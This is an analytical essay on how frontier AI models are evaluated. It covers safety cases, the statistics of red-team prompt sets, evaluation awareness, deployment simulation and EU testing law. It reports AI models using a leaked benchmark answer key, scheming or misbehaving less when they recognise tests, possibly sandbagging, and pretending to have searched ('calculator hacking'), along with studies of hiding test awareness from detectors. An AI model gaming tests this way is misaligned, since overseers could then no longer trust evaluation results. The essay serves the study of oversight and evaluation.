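Anthropic therefore kept its existing safeguards for a model above CB-1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it had a weaker model answer risky requests and expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Even so, the filters caught too much legitimate work. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks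 by about 85% in August, though Fable still could not help with dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

The CB-2 decision seems reasonable, since producing an unworkable plan faster does not replace an expert. But the evidence for the speed-up is weak, because it comes from graders' estimates and participants' opinions. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it had. The low feasibility scores may also be misleading, because the teams reported operational problems that were partly due to the software around the model, and a better set-up might have produced better plans.

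Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have led to the opposite one. He also doubts that this method will detect a truly dangerous model in advance. A published rule, such as treating any feasibility score of 6 or more as crossing the threshold, would be somewhat arbitrary but would let outsiders check the decision.

The lack of a clear rule matters more when people disagree about the result. Mowshowitz thinks the same model should have crossed a different Anthropic threshold, on AI's contribution to AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

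### What a safety case adds

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, is a structured argument that a system is safe in a specific setting, either during training or in deployment. "Safe" here means safe enough, since no system is free of risk. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

A safety case for releasing Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 would need at least these claims about biology:

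- Even with the model's help, an expert team could not produce a workable plan for a novel weapon.
- The exercise brought out most of the model's ability, and the model did not deliberately underperform.
- The harmless research problems were a fair substitute for work on weapons.
- The filters on Fable, and the checks on who can use Mythos, would prevent serious misuse of the abilities the model does have.

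The feasibility scores support only the first claim, and only if the next two are also true. Someone reading a list of scores could easily miss this. In a safety case, the developer has to state these assumptions, so a critic can challenge the weakest one. The weakest here might be the claim about elicitation, given the teams' software problems.

Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards will contain it, and AISI has published a template for the first argument and an example of the second. The first argument is simpler because the developer does not have to show that safeguards will withstand every attack. But it fails once the model crosses the threshold for that ability, and the developer then has to rely on safeguards.

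Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, one of which is that a model is "very unlikely" to have unknown severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Four weaker claims support this one, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

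Several pieces of weak evidence can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability of severe misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of four independent pieces of evidence halves the odds. The odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If all four pieces depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may count for little more than one, and the odds would fall only to about 1 to 8, or 11%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several pieces of evidence at once.

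A well-organised argument can still be wrong, and the developer who usually writes it usually wants to release the model. Anthropic also has to claim that it has considered enough threats, which is especially hard to prove because the evidence would have to cover dangers nobody has thought of. The *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude, but this is no substitute for an outside reviewer because Claude is the subject of the assessment.

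### Testing before the model is finished

An evaluation just before release may come too late, because the developer's staff may already have used the model for months. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

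This affects when evaluators should test. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. Suppose it doubles every four months, and a company tests only at releases, which are six months apart. Just before the second release, its staff could be using a model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long as the last tested model could. With monthly tests, the factor would be only about 1.2. Monthly tests would have to be cheap, so a company might run question sets and short agent tasks each month and bring in expert teams when the scores jump.

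Safety cases can also cover this period, since AISI's definition includes training as well as deployment. Anthropic already reviews models before its staff begin to use them. AISI wants to develop good practice with companies, which it says might later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. Under this voluntary approach, a developer that gets a worrying result halfway through training can decide for itself whether to stop.

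## What a test result can and cannot prove

A worrying result during training gives a developer something to investigate. A reassuring result is harder to judge. If a model refuses hundreds of dangerous requests, it may be safe, the testers may have sent too few requests or the wrong kind, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

### No failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a model has the same small probability p of giving a harmful answer to each prompt, and the prompts are independent trials. The chance of no harmful answers in n prompts is then (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

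(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n tests in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still fail on nearly 0.6% of similar prompts, or about one in 174. If people sent it 100,000 such requests a day, it might give more than 500 harmful answers a day.

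Testers can also start from the failure rate that worries them and work out how many prompts they need. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model that does fail at that rate. If the rate is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of false certification below 5%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the rate is 0.1%, the testers need 2,995 prompts, and a test with 520 would find no failures 59% of the time.

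Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 each, they would detect it only 23% of the time.

### How far a result should change the odds

To decide how much a test result should change its mind, a regulator needs the likelihood ratio rather than an upper bound. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the regulator's earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

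Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or half that. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

If the regulator thought the two rates equally likely before the test, it should now think there is a 44% chance that the higher one is right, only slightly below the 50% it started with. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and for a single failure in 520 prompts. Each cell contains the likelihood ratio, followed by the new probability of the higher rate, starting from 50%.

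| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 (7%) | 0.15 (13%) |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 (44%) | 1.54 (61%) |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 (49%) | 1.95 (66%) |

If a system fails on 1% of prompts, testers should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a test with no failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If it fails on 0.01%, they should expect no failures, so a clean result does little to distinguish that rate from an even lower one. Clean results are therefore the weakest evidence about the rarest harms, which may include the catastrophic ones.

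Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure counts in the model's favour, because testers would expect more failures at the higher rate and one failure fits the lower rate better.

One failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean result if the regulator wants to know whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all. Suppose a capable model would produce it for 0.1% of prompts, so that a test of 520 prompts has a 41% chance of revealing the ability. Suppose also that 1% of such tests on a model without the ability would wrongly report a failure, perhaps because testers misjudge an answer. A reported failure then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.41/0.01, or 41, while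 a clean result multiplies them by 0.59/0.99, or about 0.6. Testers should try to reproduce any failure they find, because this makes a false report much less likely.

How much evidence a regulator needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, a clean result must reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts when distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, but about 92,000 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%. Even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds if the rate of concern were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the rates for catastrophic misuse are that low. If they are, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for these harms and find other kinds of evidence.

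These figures partly reflect Kaur's decision to compare each failure rate with one half as high. Comparing it with a model that never fails would roughly halve the number of prompts needed, but that would not make the rarest harms much easier to test for.

Skilled red-teaming is one alternative to fixed prompts. Suppose an expert team would succeed in breaking 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Testers would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much about whether a failure rate was 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Readers therefore need both success rates to interpret a failed attack. Developers can estimate the rate for dangerous models by having the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability,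 but Kaur found that they almost never report it.

### What counts as an independent trial

All these calculations assume that the results for different prompts are independent. Real benchmarks rarely meet this assumption, because their writers often produce many prompts by paraphrasing a few templates, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten paraphrases of each template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 520 prompts then count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%. If all ten paraphrases always had the same result, the test would be equivalent to 52 trials and the bound would be nearly 6%. The correction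 is approximate, so Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the clustering for a published figure.

An expert red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the previous answer, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again from the beginning.

A report can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers to four of 328 test prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, so anywhere from four to 20 answers could have been harmful. Because users receive individual answers, the rate they would experience could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

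### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even a large set of independent prompts supports conclusions only about prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference may not be a fault, since a test of misuse should resemble what attackers write, and most of these users were presumably not attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check the benchmarks against.

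A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports on a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks, so a company could advertise a score of 45% as evidence of skill even though most of that score required no skill.

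A test also needs ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use closely enough for the results to carry over. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models performed well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources. Some participants left out information that the model needed, and some did not follow good advice. A regulator that had seen only the models' own scores would have expected the models to improve people's accuracy.

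Simulated users don't fully solve this problem. According to Caban, researchers who tested shopping agents found that success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer. The simulations also overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

### What 194,955 questions leave out

A set of valid tests can still miss important dangers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to consider. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, all of which matter to scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological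 or nuclear weapons.

Caban applies this finding to the "entire public benchmark corpus", which is much too broad, because Prandi and colleagues analysed only six benchmarks. Most of these test general knowledge, reasoning or social bias, and one, MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, which are more relevant to hacking and automated research. They also left out SecureBio's biology test, although their survey listed it among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They acknowledge that companies commission specialised tests from outside groups such as METR.

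An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but it missed about a quarter of the capability labels they assigned. It could therefore have missed a few relevant questions, though probably not thousands.

The larger categories also provide weaker evidence than their size suggests. More than 100,000 questions count as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact, but most of these are ordinary exam questions. A wrong answer might show only that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Most of the roughly 800 questions on misalignment are about ethical theories, and a model could answer them perfectly and still act against its users' wishes.

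The study is good evidence that a developer can't use high scores on these six benchmarks to show that it has assessed the risk of losing control, but not that nobody tests for this risk. Counting questions is also a poor way to measure coverage, since one long task in which an agent can disable its monitoring could be more informative than a thousand multiple-choice questions about oversight.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

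Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can invalidate a capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified its questions as coming from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, then found the answer key and used it. In safety tests, the main worry is that a model that recognizes a test will behave better than it does in real use.

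Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

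Seemingly minor choices can affect the results. For example, every model rated real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with other companies' models. Question wordings that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another. Most importantly, the question itself suggests the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues therefore measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted.

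Developers more often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, which can seriously underestimate awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from AISI for two models. Awareness appeared to fall in the written reasoning, where Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test 11.0% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3% of the time. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

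A third approach is to look for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes, simple classifiers that read this activity. In all six open models they studied, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely helped predict which responses did. Test questions and ordinary chat also differ in subject and style, so a probe may detect those differences rather than awareness.

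Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so it is hard to check a detector of that recognition. To get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three types of detector that had no information about the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The best had a median score of 0.72 across four sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and did no better than chance on one set.

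That experiment covered a single model, whose awareness of being tested varied oddly between benchmarks. When it had been given the rule but not told whether it was in a test, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but only 5% on HarmBench. It seems to have recognised exam questions much more readily than safety tests, so the detectors might perform differently on awareness of safety tests, the kind that most concerns regulators.

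### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Experiments that manipulate a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened the internal signal associated with this awareness. When they weakened it in the model Qwen3, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 20% to 42%. In QwQ, the share fell from 36% to 29%, possibly because a model is more willing to do something harmful if it thinks the situation isn't real. Awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous in a safety test than it is, as well as safer.

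What a model believes a test is for may also affect the result. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that a model was more likely to comply with a request if it believed the test measured its capabilities.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research provided some of the most direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can hide bad behaviour. They trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. The models then took fewer covert actions but also reasoned more about whether they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they added more of it. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the models' awareness of being tested.

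Other studies have found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing remarks about tests hardly changed the answers of open reasoning models. This may mean that awareness of being tested has little effect on those models, or only that the remarks have little effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detectable remark about testing from one model's reasoning, its behaviour in tests and in apparent real use still differed by seven percentage points. In a second model, the difference was 65 points.

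### When awareness makes a result wrong

A high rate of test awareness doesn't prove that a safety result is wrong, because a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. But an evaluator may still decide it can't draw a conclusion. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside group declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

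In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is about 25% and the claim is false.

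This difference is easy to misjudge. Suppose a model recognises 400 of 1,000 tests and misbehaves in four of them (1%), while it misbehaves in 30 of the other 600 (5%). Recognising the tests might have improved its behaviour, or those tests might have been the crudest ones, in which it would rarely have misbehaved anyway. To separate these explanations, testers should write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the results. With 300 runs of each version, rates of 1% and 5% would give a difference of four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one to seven points.

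Writing a convincing second version of a test can be difficult. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so adding realistic emails and file names may not help much. Testers could also suppress the internal signal of this awareness, as *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* demonstrated on a specially trained model, but this requires access to the model's internals. Another option is deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations.

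How much it matters that a model knows it is being tested depends on the claim. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation. The same result is much weaker evidence of how often the model would attempt this in real use. A claim that a model rarely behaves badly is the most vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same test results.

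A low capability score does not prove that a model lacks the capability, since the model could be deliberately underperforming. A larger test would not necessarily help. If the model holds back whenever it recognises a test, 520 poor answers may give testers little more information than one. Testers would learn more by changing the conditions, for example by training the model further on the task, than by adding prompts.

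### What a regulator needs to see

Developers often leave out the figures needed for these calculations. Kaur looked at nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them gave no measure of how much graders agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this omission may be less common in the field as a whole.

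Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "validity case" for each claim on which an important decision depends. A validity case focuses on what a piece of evidence means and how far anyone may rely on it, whereas a safety case argues that a system is safe enough. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people. For example, an employer might have good evidence that a model predicts how long employees will stay, but none that a low score means an applicant is lazy. The employer would then have to drop the claim about laziness, however accurate the predictions were.

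The seven questions in the validity case also apply to safety evaluations. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its chatbot won't explain how to make a certain poison, because it never did so in a test of 520 prompts. The table adapts the questions to this claim and gives invented answers, including details that Kaur and Vishwarupe and colleagues would want in a report.

| Question | The developer's answer |
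|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Version 3 gives usable instructions in response to fewer than 1.1% of direct requests in English. |
| Do the observations support it? | Two chemists checked 100 answers and agreed with the automatic grader on 97. |
| What could undermine it? | The prompts come from 52 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within each. The model mentioned a test in 8% of runs. It also refused all 200 requests in a version without obvious signs of a test. |
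| Why does it apply to real use? | The test used the product's own filters and instructions. It did not cover other languages or long conversations. |
| What may the regulator conclude? | Direct requests rarely succeed. The result does not cover skilled attackers. |
| Who answers a challenge? | A named manager, and an outside laboratory that has the prompts. |
| When does the result expire? | When the developer changes the model or its tools, or when anyone reproduces a failure. |

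Mukundan and colleagues describe four possible findings. If a claim has no clear meaning, the institution must rewrite or withdraw it. If the evidence is too weak, the institution must collect more, narrow the use or not rely on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the regulator allows only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution stops relying on it and reconsiders earlier decisions. In the poison example, the regulator could accept the limited claim about direct requests. If the developer also says that nobody can get the instructions out of the model, the regulator should find the evidence for that claim too weak.

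The validity case is an untried proposal and sets no general standard for how much evidence is enough. Developers could fill it with the kind of pasted text that officials used in Canada's claims assessment. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template proves nothing by itself, and want reviewers to have relevant expertise and full access to the evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, likewise recommends standard terms of access for outside evaluators. It also recommends that policymakers ensure people can still read models' reasoning.

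Developers could train their models on any test prompts that become public. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that they could also train models on published methods for detecting test awareness, and a model might then stop showing the signs but still behave differently in tests. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some test sets private. A regulator could then publish the number of trials, the failures and the grading rules, and let only approved reviewers see the prompts. The public could check the arithmetic but would have to trust the reviewers' judgement of the prompts.

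## How systems are tested under real conditions

The developer in the poison example could tell a regulator how its chatbot answers 520 prompts that testers wrote, but not how often real users would get dangerous instructions from it. To find that out, testers need real conversations, real users or real cases. Failures in more realistic tests can hurt more people, so it makes sense to start with the safest method and move on only when testers can learn nothing more from it.

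### From old records to new users

Testing a system on past cases puts nobody at risk. The retailer in the hiring example could run its tool on last year's 20,000 applications, compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions, and repeat the test for every new version. But like the earlier pilot, old records can't show how many rejected applicants would have been good hires. And if last year's recruiters favoured men, a tool that also favours men will seem accurate.

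The next step is to run the system silently on live cases, with staff unable to see its output. Three months would give the retailer about 5,000 applications, including the photographed CVs that the laboratory test missed. Silent running cannot show how people respond to the system. In the earlier example, recruiters reinstated 120 of the 200 women whom the tool had unfairly screened out, which a silent test could not have revealed. Testers should also agree beforehand on what to do if the system contradicts staff, such as when a hospital's silent sepsis alarm goes off for a patient whose doctors think she is fine and the testers have to decide whether to tell them.

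In a supervised pilot, the output affects actual cases and staff check it, as in Amsterdam's trial of an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The main danger in interpreting a pilot is that the supervision may not last. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, and during the pilot staff review every rejection and catch four-fifths of the mistakes. Only 1% of applicants are then wrongly rejected. If staff later have time to review only a quarter of the rejections, the figure rises to 4%, although the tool has not changed. A pilot report should therefore give the error rate before and after staff corrections.

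A pilot also has no built-in comparison. If complaints fall during the trial, the cause may be the tool or just a quiet season. A randomised field trial provides a comparison by using chance to decide which cases get the tool, but it needs a lot of cases. A welfare office would need about 2,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 5% to 7%.

Even that assumes the cases are independent. Caseworkers who use the tool on some cases may start to treat their other cases differently, so it is safer to assign each caseworker, with all their cases, to one group. If each handles 50 cases, and the results within a caseload have a correlation of 0.02, the office needs about 4,400 cases, or 88 caseworkers, in each group. If the tool does have this effect, the trial will lead to about 88 more wrongful refusals than the usual process would have, and the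 office needs a plan for finding the people affected and correcting the errors.

Staged release is the most realistic kind of test because the product is already in use. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 ends in a serious failure. If the developer gives a new version to 1% of users for a month, it can expect about three failures and has a 95% chance of at least one. A full release would have caused about 300 in the same month. Staged release works only if the developer notices the failures and can withdraw the new version. Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

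### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation applies the first of these methods to chatbots. OpenAI tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in its GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
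2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developer adds any that it finds to a list of known kinds, fixes the grading instructions for each, and has another AI model count them. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations and checks the forecast.

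Users never see the simulated replies. The conversations are real, so they also look real to the model. When OpenAI asked a model to identify which conversations came from tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For nine of them, all involving forbidden content, it could compare deployment simulation with its usual tests, which use prompts that have provoked bad answers before. In 13 cases the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). Simulation was right in every case the usual tests got right, and in five more. Three of those five concerned extremist content, for which the usual tests had found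 no failures in either model and so gave no forecast. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the behaviour is common or rare. That figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour were about a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell common from rare will get a high correlation. Forecasts that were always exactly half the true rate would get a perfect one.

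These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For harassment and emotional reliance, OpenAI would have made more accurate predictions by assuming that the rates would not change than by using the simulation. The simulation also underestimated the previous model's harassment rate, putting it at 37.6. When a simulation is wrong by a similar factor for both models, the error largely cancels out when the two are compared. This helps explain why the method predicts whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself.

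On average, deployment simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though it came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It came closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. For now, the method is probably best used as a warning system, in which a forecast of a large change prompts someone to look more closely.

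The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they say they have since addressed. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

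Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in the third step works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's later audit of a simulated release of that model detected it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but improved its software and replaced them on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. The team later corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the rival methods look better. No version of the forecasts clearly beat the assumption that rates would stay the same.

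Testing on old conversations is still likely to miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on features introduced with the new model. OpenAI left out business customers, outside software built on its models, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the forecasts don't cover them.

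Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, since the files and websites they worked with may have changed. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, using copies of the original code and records of earlier tool use. An AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Regulators and academics could do a rougher version of this exercise without a company's private records. OpenAI repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. That accuracy is too low to justify blocking a release, but the forecasts could help a regulator decide which of a company's claims to question.

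### Putting users in the test

A grader in a deployment simulation judges the model's reply but not what the user does next. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a medical trial with 1,298 participants that shows how much can go wrong after the model replies.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the right kind of help 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the group not assigned a chatbot.

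The conversations show where accuracy was lost. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of them. The other third failed while the user was describing the problem, often because the user left something out. About half of the remaining cases failed between the model's reply and the user's final answer. Better follow-up questions might help with the first problem, and shorter, clearer advice with the second. A benchmark that gives the model the whole scenario at once can't detect either problem.

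The participants were not ill and nobody acted on the advice, so the trial put no patients at risk. This also limits what the trial shows, since someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully or take the answer more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. A developer would have to repeat the trial with users to establish that, because a higher score on medical questions would not be enough.

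### What EU law requires of a test

When a trial involves actual job applicants or patients, lawmakers have to decide what testers may do to them. The EU's AI Act allows real-world testing in two settings and imposes obligations in both.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave every member state until August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox. Firms take part for a limited time, and the plan they agree with the supervising authority can include a test in real conditions. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many firms will want to take part. Entry is voluntary, the authority can't relax the Act's rules, and a firm that completes the programme gets no presumption that its product complies. The firm does get a report that can speed up later checks, and protection from fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's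 guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

Sandboxes began in financial technology, where Britain's regulator opened the first in 2016. Venture investment tends to be higher where they exist, according to studies that Ahern cites, but findings on competition are mixed and few researchers have measured the effects. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time to help a small number of firms.

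Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox. The company that sells the retailer its CV tool could run one, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the text adopted in 2024, the company would send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and register the test. If the authority did not reply within 30 days, the company could treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test could last up to six months, and the company could extend it by another six if it notified the authority and explained why. Qualified people would have to oversee the test. The company would have to report any serious incident, and suspend or end the test unless it fixed the problem at once.

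The article also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is hard in hiring because, although the retailer can reopen a rejected application at any time, that won't help the applicant if somebody else already has the job. To comply in substance, recruiters would need to read the rejected CVs before filling each vacancy.

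Before people consent to a test, Article 61 requires the tester to tell them its purpose and length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can refuse or withdraw without being disadvantaged. Tests for policing do not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

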